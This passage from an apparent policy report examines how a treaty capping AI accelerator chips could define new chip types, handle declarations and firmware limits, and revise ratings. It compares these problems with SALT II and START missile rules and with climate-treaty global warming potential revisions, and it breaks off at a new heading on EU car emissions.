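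Secrecy also made the SCC hard to defend in public. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that people heard specific charges of cheating but only general assurances in reply, and were more inclined to believe the charges. New regulations (Standing Consultative Commission, 1997) kept the meetings private but allowed the parties to publish the agreements they reached, unless they decided otherwise.

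## When is a chip a new type, and what must be disclosed about it?

A chip should count as a new type if any feature that matters for AI differs by more than a set margin from every chip already declared. The SALT II and START treaties used similar tests for missiles. The SALT II test led to a long dispute over one Soviet missile, largely because the two governments had never agreed on the measurements of the older missile used for comparison. START required both governments to exchange such data and let inspectors check it.

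### The 5% test in SALT II

SALT II allowed each country to test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. The *SALT II Text* (1979), which prints the treaty with its agreed interpretations, defines a new type by comparison with missiles the parties had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. A missile was new if it differed from these in its number of stages, in the type of propellant (liquid or solid) used in any stage, or by more than 5% in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

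The 5% figure came from the limits of surveillance. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), the Carter administration first wanted to ban almost all modifications, including better guidance. The US Defense Department, which had planned its own improvements, opposed this. Negotiators also realised that photographs and remote monitoring would probably not reveal changes smaller than 5%. The final test therefore ignored guidance, although a more accurate missile could be far more dangerous without being larger.

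A missile's measurements can change during development, so SALT II fixed the measurements of the one permitted new type only after its 25th launch, or after the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. After that, no measurement could differ from its fixed value by more than 5%. The measurements of the missiles used in the last twelve of those launches also had to be within 10% of each other, which stopped a country from testing several different missiles under one name.

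### The SS-25 dispute

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads, and declared it as its one new type. In February 1983 it tested another missile, which the United States called the SS-25. Soviet officials said this was a modernised SS-13, a missile first tested in 1965 and deployed in small numbers.

The SS-13 and SS-25 both had three stages and solid fuel, so the dispute was about measurements, especially throw-weight. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50% above the SS-13's, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

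The SS-25 could have been legal if both estimates were moderately wrong. For example, if US analysts put the throw-weight of the SS-13 at 100 units and that of the SS-25 at 150, but the true figures were 120 and 125, the actual difference would be only about 4%.

The United States could not easily rule this out. It had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight and throw-weight, because its surveillance was weaker in the 1960s and the Soviet Union did not disclose its missiles' specifications. American estimates also varied. The Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM* gives the US position as twice the throw-weight, not 50% more.

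Data on the new missile was incomplete too. Test missiles radio measurements, called telemetry, to the ground, and the Soviets encrypted much of it. SALT II banned encryption only if it impeded verification, and US officials conceded that deciding whether it did was a judgement call. American surveillance ships near the landing area were reportedly out of operation during at least one test.

US officials also made a second charge, which applied even if the Soviet explanation was true. If an older type of single-warhead missile had an aiming device, SALT II required the warhead to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight, so that countries couldn't secretly leave room for more warheads. US intelligence estimated the SS-25's share at 40–50%. The Soviets said it was above 50% and implied that they had replaced the warhead with a lighter instrument package during tests.

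In March 1983 President Reagan said hard evidence of a violation was difficult to establish. After two years of Soviet tests, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) concluded that the SS-25 missile was a prohibited second new type. The Soviet news agency Tass denied that there was a second new type, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. The US defence secretary said the Soviet Union had deployed 72 of the missiles by June 1986.

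In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1987) listed the SS-25 among the violations that had led him to stop observing SALT II in May 1986. The US case was probably stronger by then than in 1984, when the Federation of American Scientists judged the evidence insufficient. But neither government could prove its case to the other without agreed figures for the SS-13.

The Federation suggested that the United States should have listed the Soviet missiles eligible for modernisation. A compute treaty could go further by recording the specifications of every existing accelerator model at signature and storing sealed samples of each. If a maker later described a chip as a minor revision of the H100, inspectors could test both the new chip and a stored H100.

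### What START changed

START, signed in 1991, compared a missile with every type already declared. The U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* gives the new criteria.

| Feature | New type under SALT II | New type under START |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | any change | any change |
| Propellant type of any stage | any change | any change |
| Launch weight | more than 5% | 10% or more |
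| Length | more than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | more than 5% | 5% or more, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | more than 5% | an increase of 21% or more, if the first stage's length also changes by 5% or more |

Under START, an increase in throw-weight no longer made a missile a new type unless the length of its first stage had also changed. Inspectors could measure that length directly, so a disputed estimate of throw-weight was no longer enough to accuse a country of building a new type.

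START also had a category for smaller changes. Under the treaty's *Agreed Statements*, a missile was a "variant" of an existing type if one of its dimensions differed by more than 3% but by too little to make it a new type. A country could also declare a variant for a smaller difference.

Being new had different consequences under the two treaties. SALT II allowed only one new type, so the Soviets had a reason to call the SS-25 old. START gave each new type its own warhead count, so a country might want to call an old missile new to get a lower count. To limit this, START set a minimum count for many new types:

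minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead, rounded down

For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,900 kg and a lightest warhead of 100 kg, the formula gives 7.6, so the missile would count as carrying at least seven warheads even if its owner had tested it with three. A compute treaty would create the same temptation to understate capability, because a maker could rename a chip to seek a lower rating.

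The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that the parties treated the initial figures for existing missiles as "agreed" and recorded throw-weight to the nearest 50 kg. They then notified each other of changes. Before deploying a new type, a country had to exhibit it so that the other's inspectors could measure it and compare the results with the declared data.

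Inspectors could not measure throw-weight with a tape measure, so the parties exchanged telemetry recordings from test flights. The U.S. State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol* also prevented a country from understating a missile's throw-weight in tests. The throw-weight demonstrated for a new land-based missile had to be at least the calculated maximum that it could carry 11,000 km. The parties normally disregarded the first seven tests, since early missiles may not be typical. But one of these tests counted if its throw-weight exceeded that of later tests by more than 20% or 250 kg, whichever was less.

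Under START, any bomber type with a planform area (the area of its outline seen from above) of more than 310 square metres counted as a heavy bomber unless its owner satisfied the other party that it was not one. A compute treaty could similarly presume that any undeclared chip above a certain silicon area is an accelerator.

Under START, if a weapon fitted none of the treaty's definitions, either party could raise it as a possible "new kind" of strategic arm in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. This clause gave the parties a right to discuss the weapon but, like the ABM Treaty's provision on new technologies, set no rule for how to treat it in the meantime. A similar clause for chips would suit a design that computes with light or continuous voltages and so has no bit length to enter in the TPP formula.

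### A new payload on an old missile

The United States and Russia had to apply New START, which entered into force in 2011, to one such weapon, Russia's Avangard, a manoeuvring glider that carries a nuclear warhead. American officials had recognised during the negotiations that gliders launched by missiles might count as a new kind of arm. But Russia mounted the Avangard on the SS-19, a missile that both countries had declared decades earlier, so the Avangard came under the existing limits. Russia showed the system to US inspectors in November 2019 and deployed it the following month.

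START assigned the same number of warheads to every missile of a type, while New START counted the warheads on each deployed missile, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains. New START's method was more accurate, but inspectors had to check individual missiles. A compute treaty would similarly have to choose between rating each type of chip once and rating each chip as its owner has configured it. With millions of chips, rating by type is much more practical.

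### Testing a 5% rule on the H100 and H200

Like the Avangard, the Nvidia H200 adds a new component to an older system. It has the H100's arithmetic speed but more and faster memory.

| | H100 | H200 | Difference | New under a 5% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | about 15,824 | about 0% | no |
| Memory | 80 GB | 141 GB | +76% | yes |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | +43% | yes |

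If the rule covered only TPP, Nvidia would not have to declare the H200, even though a model with 100 GB of parameters fits on one H200 and needs two H100s. If the rule covered any important feature, as in SALT II, the H200 would be a new type, although its rating would stay the same under a treaty that counts only TPP. The parties would then already have the data if they later added memory to the formula.

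A rule that covers every feature would also split one product into several types. The three speeds of Huawei's Ascend 950DT are more than 5% apart, so one silicon design would become three types. It would be better to follow START's distinction between types and variants. The silicon design would define the type, and each version sold would be a variant with its own rating. The H200 would then be a variant of the H100's type but would still need its own declaration.

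Makers also have to compare each revision with the original declaration, not just the previous revision. Otherwise, a maker could raise a chip's speed by 4% ten times and end up 48% faster without ever declaring a new type.

Even a 5% margin is large when a company makes millions of chips. A 5% undercount of Nvidia's estimated 2026 production would hide 1.15 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's estimated output that year. The margin should therefore determine only when a maker has to file a new declaration. Every chip of a variant should count at the highest speed any chip of that variant can reach.

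### What a declaration should contain

A treaty declaration would need the figures that US licence applications already require, plus several other items, because it is meant to establish both what a chip could do and how its maker sells it.

| What the maker declares | Why it matters | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Product names; number and area of dies | identifies the type and prevents disputes over what one chip is | X-ray or open a sample |
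| Dense speed in every number format, and which units contribute | determines the rating | run agreed test programs |
| Arithmetic units present, units working, and how the maker disabled the rest | reveals capacity that an owner might restore | examine an opened sample |
| Capacity and bandwidth of on-chip and separate memory | affects inference and may enter a later formula | run test programs |
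| Link bandwidth and largest linked group | affects large training runs | test a complete system |
| Highest clock speed and power consumption | limits how fast the working units can run | measure samples under full load |
| Firmware version and its digital fingerprint | reveals later changes to the chip's built-in control software | compare fingerprints |

The new-type test need not cover every row. For example, a new firmware version would require a notification, but it would require a new declaration only if it changed the chip's performance by more than the margin.

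Makers could file in two stages, with a provisional declaration due when the first working samples come back from the factory and a final one due before the first delivery to a data centre. The final declaration would come late because a chip's specifications can change. Rubin's published memory bandwidth, for example, fell by 13% after its launch, so a binding declaration at launch would have been wrong. SALT II fixed a missile's measurements late for the same reason.

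In 2006, Russia gave a provisional throw-weight of just over a tonne for its Bulava submarine missile, noting that flight tests would confirm the figure, while its count of six warheads seemed final (*Bulava has six warheads*, 2006). A chipmaker could likewise mark each figure as provisional or final. For example, it might know the die area months before the final clock speed.

Before the final declaration, inspectors would choose perhaps a dozen chips from normal production and test them. The results should agree closely, as SALT II required of a new missile's last twelve test launches. If they did not, the maker would have to explain why or declare more than one variant.

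The tests should also prevent makers from holding back, as START's throw-weight rule did. Inspectors could calculate a chip's theoretical maximum and compare it with the declared speed:

peak speed = working units × operations per unit per cycle × cycles per second

A chip with 500 units, each performing 1,000 operations per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second, has a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s. If the maker declared 700 TFLOP/s, it would have to show what physically prevents the chip from going faster. Results from early samples would not normally count, but if an early sample was much faster than the final chips, the maker would again have to show what physically limits the final chips.

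These procedures would take a lot of negotiation. The U.S. Defense Department lists more than 50 agreements that START's commission reached, including separate ones on weighing missiles, confirming first-stage dimensions and supplying equipment to play back telemetry tapes. One agreement covered the exhibition of the RS-12M Variant 2, a later relative of the SS-25, and another covered the size criteria that inspectors used for it. Introducing one missile could therefore require changing the inspection rules as well as the data.

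### Protecting trade secrets

Nvidia and Huawei already publish most of the speeds and memory figures in the table. The sensitive items are unreleased products, detailed chip layouts and the number of defective units, which could reveal how well a factory is performing. Huawei might object most to disclosing the number of defective units, because US officials could use it to judge how well their restrictions on Chinese chipmaking are working.

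START's confidentiality rules would solve only part of this problem. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* restricted the public release of some notifications, such as those reporting the accidental loss of a weapon, but the rival government still received them. Chipmakers and their governments would want to keep some data from the rival government as well.

The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent. Inspectors had to tell the permitted SS-25 from the banned SS-20 while the missile was inside its launch canister. The SS-25 had one warhead and the SS-20 had three, so they emitted different patterns of neutrons. Under procedures the two countries agreed on in December 1989, inspectors could measure the pattern from outside the canister without seeing the warhead's design.

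Chip inspectors could work in a similar way. They would run the test programs at a laboratory that both governments accept, and the laboratory would report only the declared figures and whether the samples matched them. It could also open a sample, use images of the chip to check the number of arithmetic units against the declaration, and then destroy the images. Both governments would have to trust the equipment and the staff, so they would probably want to inspect the equipment beforehand and have their own experts present.

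Even a die's area helps a rival estimate production costs and factory output, and the parties could not keep it secret if they used it to identify types. They could limit the damage by withholding the figure until the chip goes on sale, when anyone can buy one and measure it.

### When firmware changes the speed

A chip's owner can load new firmware in minutes, and firmware can set the clock speed, limit power and turn some features on or off. A chip that passed inspection at a low speed might therefore run much faster a week later. By contrast, a country cannot widen a missile after an exhibition without rebuilding it.

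Chips and missiles differ less than they first appear to. The SS-25 dispute concerned throw-weight, which was also invisible, and START dealt with it by combining physical measurements with test data. A chip also has physical features that firmware cannot change, such as its die area, arithmetic units and in-package memory, and these set an upper limit on its speed.

The treaty should rate chips by what the hardware could do under any firmware, and give a lower rating only for permanent limits. For example, most of the H20's arithmetic capacity is disabled. If owners could restore it with new firmware, each chip's TPP could rise almost sevenfold, to the level of the H100. The lower rating would be fair if Nvidia had permanently cut the connections to the unused units. To check this, inspectors would have to open and examine sample chips, and they might still miss a hidden way to reactivate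 the units.

This rule would penalise makers that use firmware to limit a chip for ordinary reasons, such as saving power. They could avoid this by making the limit permanent, but they would then lose the flexibility to sell the same chip in several versions. That loss seems acceptable, since inspectors could not check the firmware on millions of installed chips often enough to rely on firmware limits.

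Other software can also change how much useful work a chip does. Suppose a training program uses 40% of a chip's peak speed and engineers rewrite it to use 60%. The chip now does 50% more useful work, although its hardware, firmware and TPP are unchanged. A declaration can establish a chip's theoretical capacity, but the parties would have to measure real workloads to learn how much of it developers can use.

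## How do climate treaties change the exchange rates between gases?

Governments change the rates by joint decision, usually years after scientists have revised the underlying estimates. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped developed countries' emissions, a new rate applied only to limits that the parties adopted afterwards. A revision therefore could not put a country in breach of a limit it had already accepted.

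Climate negotiators needed such rates for the same reason a compute treaty would. A tonne of methane warms the planet far more than a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a single cap on both requires a way to convert between them.

### Global warming potential

The rate that governments use is global warming potential (GWP). It is the warming effect of a tonne of gas over a chosen number of years, divided by the effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide over the same years. Multiplying a country's emissions of a gas by its GWP gives a figure in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

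CO₂ equivalent = tonnes of gas × GWP

*Common metrics*, by the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), recounts the history of these values and likens them to exchange rates. The Kyoto Protocol capped the combined total for all the gases it covered, so a government could cut whichever gas was cheapest to cut.

Methane's GWP depends heavily on the number of years, because methane breaks down after about 12 years while carbon dioxide persists for centuries. Methane does most of its warming early, so its GWP falls as the period gets longer. It is about 80 over 20 years, according to *‘Bookkeeping Trick’ and Fuzzy Math Conceal the Climate Impacts of Beef* (Gustin, 2026), but 28 over 100 years in the values governments now use.

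Suppose a government can afford to prevent the emission of either one tonne of methane or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Measured over 100 years, a tonne of methane is equivalent to 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so preventing the carbon dioxide is the better choice. Measured over 20 years, it is equivalent to 80 tonnes, so preventing the methane is better. Scientists can calculate both values, but choosing between them depends on how much a government cares about the next two decades compared with the rest of the century.

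The parties chose a 100-year time horizon for global warming potential (GWP) and have kept it despite their doubts. In UNFCCC's *Decision 4/CMP.7* (2011), they noted that GWP "was not designed with a particular policy goal in mind" and that the 100-year version has limitations for short-lived gases. They then adopted 100-year values for the next round of emission limits.

### Why methane's value keeps changing

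The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has published a new 100-year value for methane in each of its assessments since 1995.

| IPCC assessment | Methane's value | Official use |
|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 21 | first Kyoto period, 2008–2012 |
| Third (2001) | 23 | none |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | second Kyoto period, 2013–2020; developed countries' inventories from 2015 |
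| Fifth (2013) | 28, or 30 for fossil methane | all countries' reporting by the end of 2024, at 28 |
| Sixth (2021) | 27.0, or 29.8 for fossil methane | none yet |

Most of the rise from 21 to 28 reflects better knowledge of methane's indirect effects. Methane helps to form ozone and adds water vapour to the upper atmosphere, and both trap heat. Later assessments gave these effects more weight and revised methane's lifetime.

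Methane's GWP also depends on carbon dioxide, which is the denominator. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide traps slightly less heat when the air already contains more of it, so methane's GWP can change even if scientists learn nothing new about methane.

The fossil value is higher because methane turns into carbon dioxide when it breaks down. The carbon in methane from a gas well is new to the atmosphere, whereas plants recently took the carbon in a cow's methane out of the air. Governments have so far declined to use the distinction, so a tonne of methane from a leaking pipeline counts the same as a tonne from a herd. Adopting the newest pair of values would lower the count for farm methane by about 4% and raise it for fossil methane by about 6%, which would help countries with many cattle and hurt gas producers.

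### How Kyoto protected existing limits

Article 3 of the *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) set each developed country's limit as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, normally 1990, multiplied by the five years of the first commitment period. Base-year and later emissions were both measured in carbon dioxide equivalents, so the value assigned to methane affected both the limit and the emissions counted against it.

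Article 5.3 required the parties to review the values regularly and revise them "as appropriate", but any revision applied only to commitment periods adopted after it. The IPCC raised methane's value to 25 in 2007, before the first period had begun, yet countries went on using 21 until that period ended in 2012. This kept their agreed limits unchanged, but for five years they counted methane at 16% less than the current scientific estimate.

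In 2011, the parties adopted the Fourth Assessment's values for the second period in *Decision 4/CMP.7*. Article 5.3 of the treaty mentions only revisions to a GWP, so the decision also applied the same protection to a change of metric. The United States faced this distinction between revising a metric and replacing it in 2006, when it introduced a different computer-performance formula under a legal power to raise the level of the existing one.

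The decision also required countries to recalculate their past emissions, including those of the base year. Under a UNFCCC (2012) draft, each government would submit complete inventories for every year from 1990 before anyone calculated its new limit. Governments could recalculate past emissions because their inventories record the tonnes of each gas separately. If they had kept only the totals in carbon dioxide equivalent, nobody could have converted the old figures.

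### One country before and after a revision

A hypothetical country emitted 58 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane in its base year. If each tonne of methane counts as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the total is 58 + 2 × 21 = 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. If the country accepts a limit of 79% of that total, it can comply by cutting either 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide or 1 million tonnes of methane.

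The table shows the effect of raising methane's value from 21 to 28, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per year.

| | Methane at 21 | Methane at 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Base-year emissions | 100 | 114 |
| Limit, if the parties leave it alone | 79 | 79 |
| Limit, if they recalculate the base year | 79 | 90 |
| Emissions after cutting carbon dioxide | 79 | 93 |
| Emissions after cutting methane | 79 | 86 |

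If the parties changed the value and left the limit alone, the country would be in breach whichever gas it had cut. Recalculating the base year would raise the limit to 90 million tonnes. The country would then have 4 million tonnes to spare if it had cut methane, but would exceed the limit by 3 million if it had cut carbon dioxide.

Recalculation therefore corrects for the general tightening but still favours countries that happened to cut the gas whose value rose. Only a rule like Article 5.3 prevents this advantage within a commitment period. A compute treaty with a fixed limit, such as 16 H100-equivalents, has no base year to recalculate, so its drafters would need another way to adjust the limit.

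### From the scientists' estimate to the legal value

A new IPCC value has no legal force until governments adopt it, and they bargain over adoption. In 2002, the parties to the UNFCCC reaffirmed the Second Assessment's 1995 values for reporting, although the Third Assessment was already available. A negotiating text from 2010, three years after the Fourth Assessment came out, still had the Second Assessment's values in square brackets, which usually mark points the parties have not settled.

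In 2018 the parties to the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets, chose the Fifth Assessment's 100-year values, or those of a later assessment if they agreed on it. In 2021 they clarified that they did not mean the value for fossil methane. In 2022 they extended the same values to all reporting under the climate convention. That decision, the UNFCCC's *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence*, gave every country until 31 December 2024 to start using them. By then the values were 11 years old, and the IPCC had replaced them.

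The 2022 decision remains in force until the conference of the parties "adopts a further decision", so countries would keep the old values if the parties deadlocked. The parties also promised to consider an update by 2028. A firm date is an improvement on Kyoto, where they tied the metric's review to the next set of limits. In 2016 they postponed that review until someone proposed a third commitment period, and there has not been one.

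Countries may also report supplementary totals under other metrics if they state the values used and which IPCC report the values came from. Parties to a compute treaty could test a new formula similarly, by publishing totals under it for a few years before it affected anyone's limit.

The clean development mechanism, which gave projects in developing countries credits for reducing emissions, also had no agreed values after the second Kyoto period ended. For reductions from 2021 onward, its board told project developers to use the lowest value for each gas from the Second, Fourth and Fifth Assessments, according to UNFCCC's *Global warming potential values under the temporary measures*. This returned methane to 21 and set nitrous oxide at the Fifth Assessment's 265. Developers would have to apply any values that the parties later adopted.

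The lowest value was the cautious choice because it produced the fewest credits. Under a cap on chips, the cautious choice would be the highest plausible rating.

### Kigali writes the values into the treaty

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are mostly refrigerants, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The amendment's text, UNEP's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, puts the GWP values in the treaty's annexes and requires every party to use them. The values are the 100-year figures from the IPCC's Fourth Assessment, according to the industry summary *Kigali Amendment*.

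Fixed values suit a schedule that runs for decades. Most developed countries had to limit their HFC consumption to 90% of a baseline from 2019, and the limit falls to 15% from 2036. Because the values are fixed, a manufacturer can work out today how a change of product will count under those limits. The refrigerant HFC-134a has a listed value of 1,430 and HFC-32 has 675, so replacing 100 tonnes of HFC-134a with 100 tonnes of HFC-32 lowers the count from 143,000 to 67,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

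The disadvantage is that the treaty's values and the scientific ones diverge over time. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide under Kigali but as 1,300 in the same country's climate reports, which use the Fifth Assessment's value. The parties can correct the values in the annexes through the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, which is easier than amending the treaty.

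Kigali also has a default for gaps in its tables. Some hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older class of refrigerants, have no listed GWP, and the amendment assigns them a value of zero until the parties add one. HCFCs enter the HFC limits only through the baseline, so a zero makes a country's allowance slightly smaller and doesn't create a loophole.

A new HFC would be a bigger problem, because the limits cover only the substances in the annex. Kyoto's parties had the same worry. In 2011 they added nitrogen trifluoride, which electronics manufacturers use, to the gases under the cap. They also agreed that signs of companies replacing listed gases with unlisted ones would count in favour of adding more. If a chip treaty counted only listed models, companies would have a similar incentive to switch to unlisted ones, and could do so much faster.

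### GWP* and the choice of formula

About ten years ago, researchers at the University of Oxford developed an alternative called GWP* (pronounced "GWP star"). It compares methane emissions now with those of 20 years earlier, because a steady flow of a short-lived gas adds little further warming: new methane mostly replaces methane that has broken down. A version that its developers published in 2021 is:

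CO₂-warming equivalent = 28 × (4.53 × methane now − 4.25 × methane 20 years ago)

The table applies both formulas to three imaginary countries. All figures are in millions of tonnes.

| Methane 20 years ago | Methane now | Total under 100-year GWP | Total under GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 28.0 | 7.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 25.2 | −4.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 12.7 |

The country in the second row emits nine times as much methane as the one in the third, yet its GWP* total is negative. That total reasonably describes the change in temperature, because the country's past emissions had already warmed the planet and its cuts now allow a little cooling. But using GWP* to share out obligations favors countries that already had large herds.

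In Carbon Brief's *What the controversial GWP\* methane metric means for farming emissions*, experts said there was "no strong debate" about the science of GWP\*, but many opposed using the metric for national targets. In May 2026, 42 scientists and other academics published a statement on its potential misuse, according to University College Cork's *Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane* (2026). According to Duffy (2026), a national target based on "temperature neutrality" implicitly grandfathers methane, letting Ireland keep its farm emissions per person far above an equitable level.

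FarmingUK's *Farm groups call for overhaul of livestock emissions accounting* (2026) reports that 42 farming organisations from 17 countries asked governments in July to report methane separately from carbon dioxide. The groups argue that carbon dioxide must fall to net zero to stop further warming, while methane needs to decline only gradually. Separate reporting would hide nothing and would let readers apply whichever formula they prefer, but adopting a gradual decline as the target would cause problems.

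In 2025, New Zealand became the first country to adopt a target of "no additional warming". It lowered its 2050 goal for cutting farm and waste methane from 24–47% to 14–24%, and a statement by scientists attributes the change partly to the new approach, according to Business Today's *Why are scientists worried about the new global methane rules* (2026).

GWP* could distort reported progress even more. Gustin describes a study in which the consultancy Cerulogy modelled ten major livestock exporters that had pledged to help cut methane by 30% between 2020 and 2030. It found that under GWP*, they could report a 30% reduction after cutting their actual methane emissions by 0.6%. Greenpeace, which campaigns against GWP*, commissioned the study, but the result is plausible because small changes in methane emissions change the formula's output a lot.

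### How far the comparison with chips holds

The dispute over GWP* is the closest climate parallel to a dispute over chips. The two sides largely agree about how methane behaves but disagree about which formula should determine a country's obligations. Likewise, American and Chinese engineers could agree on every specification of Nvidia's Rubin and still argue over whether to rate it by 16-bit speed or by TPP. An independent technical panel could supply the measurements, as the IPCC does for gases, but it could not choose the metric on technical grounds alone.

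The comparison is weaker where companies can design the thing that a treaty counts. A farmer cannot alter methane's GWP. Chemical companies can choose which refrigerants to make, but one with a lower GWP warms the planet less per tonne, so switching to it serves the treaty's purpose. Nvidia's H20 chip, by contrast, has a low TPP but is better than the H100 at some inference work. A low rating can therefore mean either that a chip is less useful for AI or that its designers improved its performance in a way the formula doesn't count.

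Chipmakers would also supply much of the evidence. IPCC authors draw on atmospheric measurements by many independent groups, and emitters cannot stop others from measuring methane's properties. A panel rating chips would depend on the maker for early samples and technical documents, at least until it could buy the chip or test it in a laboratory.

Climate diplomacy is also too slow to copy directly. Governments took 11 years to bring the Fifth Assessment's values into use in every country's reports. Using an old value for methane causes a moderate error, because the official value has risen by a third since 1995. But Nvidia took only about four years to go from the H100 to Rubin, which is rated four to nine times as high. If a new formula for chips took as long as the Fifth Assessment's values, most of the chips it covered might not have existed when the technical panel proposed it.

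## What happens to installed chips when the metric changes?

Suppose a treaty caps two countries at 1,000,000 units of computing capacity each. State A has 1,000,000 chips rated 1.0, so it is exactly at its cap. State B has 2,000,000 chips of another type, rated 0.4, for a total of 800,000. The parties then find that B's chips do more useful work than they had thought, and raise the rating to 0.55:

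2,000,000 × 0.55 = 1,100,000

B is now 10% over its cap without having added a chip, and it would have to retire 181,819 chips to comply. If one unit is an H100-equivalent, the excess capacity would have cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, so B has good reason to block the revision unless the treaty protects what it already owns. A has the opposite incentive, because every 0.05 added to the rating puts B another 100,000 units over its cap.

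### Four remedies

Under grandfathering, B could keep all 2,000,000 chips. They would count at the new rating, but the excess over the cap would not be a violation. B could not add chips until its total fell below the cap. B would have a 10% lead over A, which would be permanent if B may replace chips that fail. If B may not replace them, and 5% of the original stock fails each year, the lead would disappear by the end of the second year.

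Grandfathering also rewards B for buying early. B has room for 500,000 more chips at the old rating. If it hears that a revision is coming, it can buy them all and keep 2,500,000 chips, with a capacity of 1,375,000 at the new rating. The parties could prevent this by protecting only chips installed before the review began.

Applying the new rating only to later purchases is more generous to B. Its old chips would still count as 800,000, which leaves room for 363,636 new ones at 0.55. Identical chips would then have different ratings depending on when B bought them, so inspectors would need reliable serial numbers. B could cheat by reporting dead chips as still installed and putting new ones in their place. If a revision lowered a rating instead, owners would want the new rating for their old chips, and might sell them and buy them back to get it.

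Re-basing changes the caps. The parties could raise B's cap in proportion to its total, so that B still uses 80% of it:

1,000,000 × 1,100,000 ÷ 800,000 = 1,375,000

A would object that it had agreed to equal caps. If the parties raised both caps to 1,100,000 instead, A could add 100,000 units and B could add none. Under either rule, B could raise its cap by changing its holdings before the calculation. A proportional cap depends on the mix of chips a country holds, so a country with several types would switch to the underrated one. An equal cap depends on B's total, so B would buy as many chips as it could.

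In a phase-in with double accounting, both countries publish two totals for, say, three years. The old total is binding during those years and the new one afterwards. B gets three years to retire its surplus, and A gains when the period ends. If B bought early and built up a stock of 2,500,000 chips, its advantage would be temporary, because it would have to retire 681,819 of them. But B might still buy them and then argue in the third year that compliance had become too expensive. The parties could bar any country over the new cap from adding chips during the phase-in.

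| Remedy | B's maximum capacity at the new rating | A's maximum capacity | B's maximum if it first buys 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 1,100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,375,000 |
| New rating for later purchases only | 1,300,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,375,000 |
| Re-basing in proportion | 1,375,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,375,000 |
| Re-basing with equal caps | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,375,000 |
| Phase-in, once complete | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

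The phase-in protects the limit best, but B has to agree to it and benefits least from it. Grandfathering with an early cut-off date and no replacements is probably easier to negotiate. B could use its chips until they wore out, and A would only have to accept a temporary gap. The Kyoto Protocol's rule, which applied new gas values only to later limits, would also work if the caps expired every few years.

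### Adding a memory limit

A revision can also add a second limit. Suppose a treaty used the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters, and the parties later added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory affects what a cluster can do, although Scher and colleagues consider it less important than arithmetic speed.

Sixteen H200s are at about the computing limit, because the H200 is as fast as the H100, but they have 16 × 141 = 2,256 GB of memory. Under the memory limit, only nine H200s, with 1,269 GB, could stay in an unmonitored cluster. The table shows the effect on other chips, using each chip's highest TPP.

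| Accelerator | Chips allowed by the computing limit alone | Chips allowed by both limits |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 |
| Blackwell | 6 | 6 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 4 | 4 |
| Rubin | 1 | 1 |
| Ascend 910C | 20 | 10 |
| Ascend 950DT (SuperPoD) | 32 | 13 |

The memory limit would not change the permitted number of Nvidia's newest chips, but it would halve the number of Huawei 910Cs and cut the number of 950DTs by more than half, because Huawei's chips have more memory relative to their arithmetic speed. The limit would have a sound technical purpose, but Chinese negotiators could fairly point out that it restricted their side more.

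The owner of sixteen H200s would not have to scrap any of them. According to the If Anyone Builds It website, which has an earlier version of the draft, owners of small clusters could move their chips to a larger, monitored data centre and keep using them remotely. A re-rating is therefore easier for owners to accept under a limit that triggers monitoring than under a national cap.

The parties might also change the computing limit, which the website suggests might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. A footnote in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* describes 16 as twice the level the accompanying book called clearly safe. A limit of eight would affect anyone with two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building.

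The website lists a staged schedule as an option for the first round of moving chips into monitored sites. Data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents would have ten days, those above 10,000 would have another 30 days, and smaller ones would follow. Parties could use similar stages whenever they lowered the limit, giving small owners the most time. The drawback, according to the website, is that a slower schedule gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

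### How the EU translated its car emissions targets

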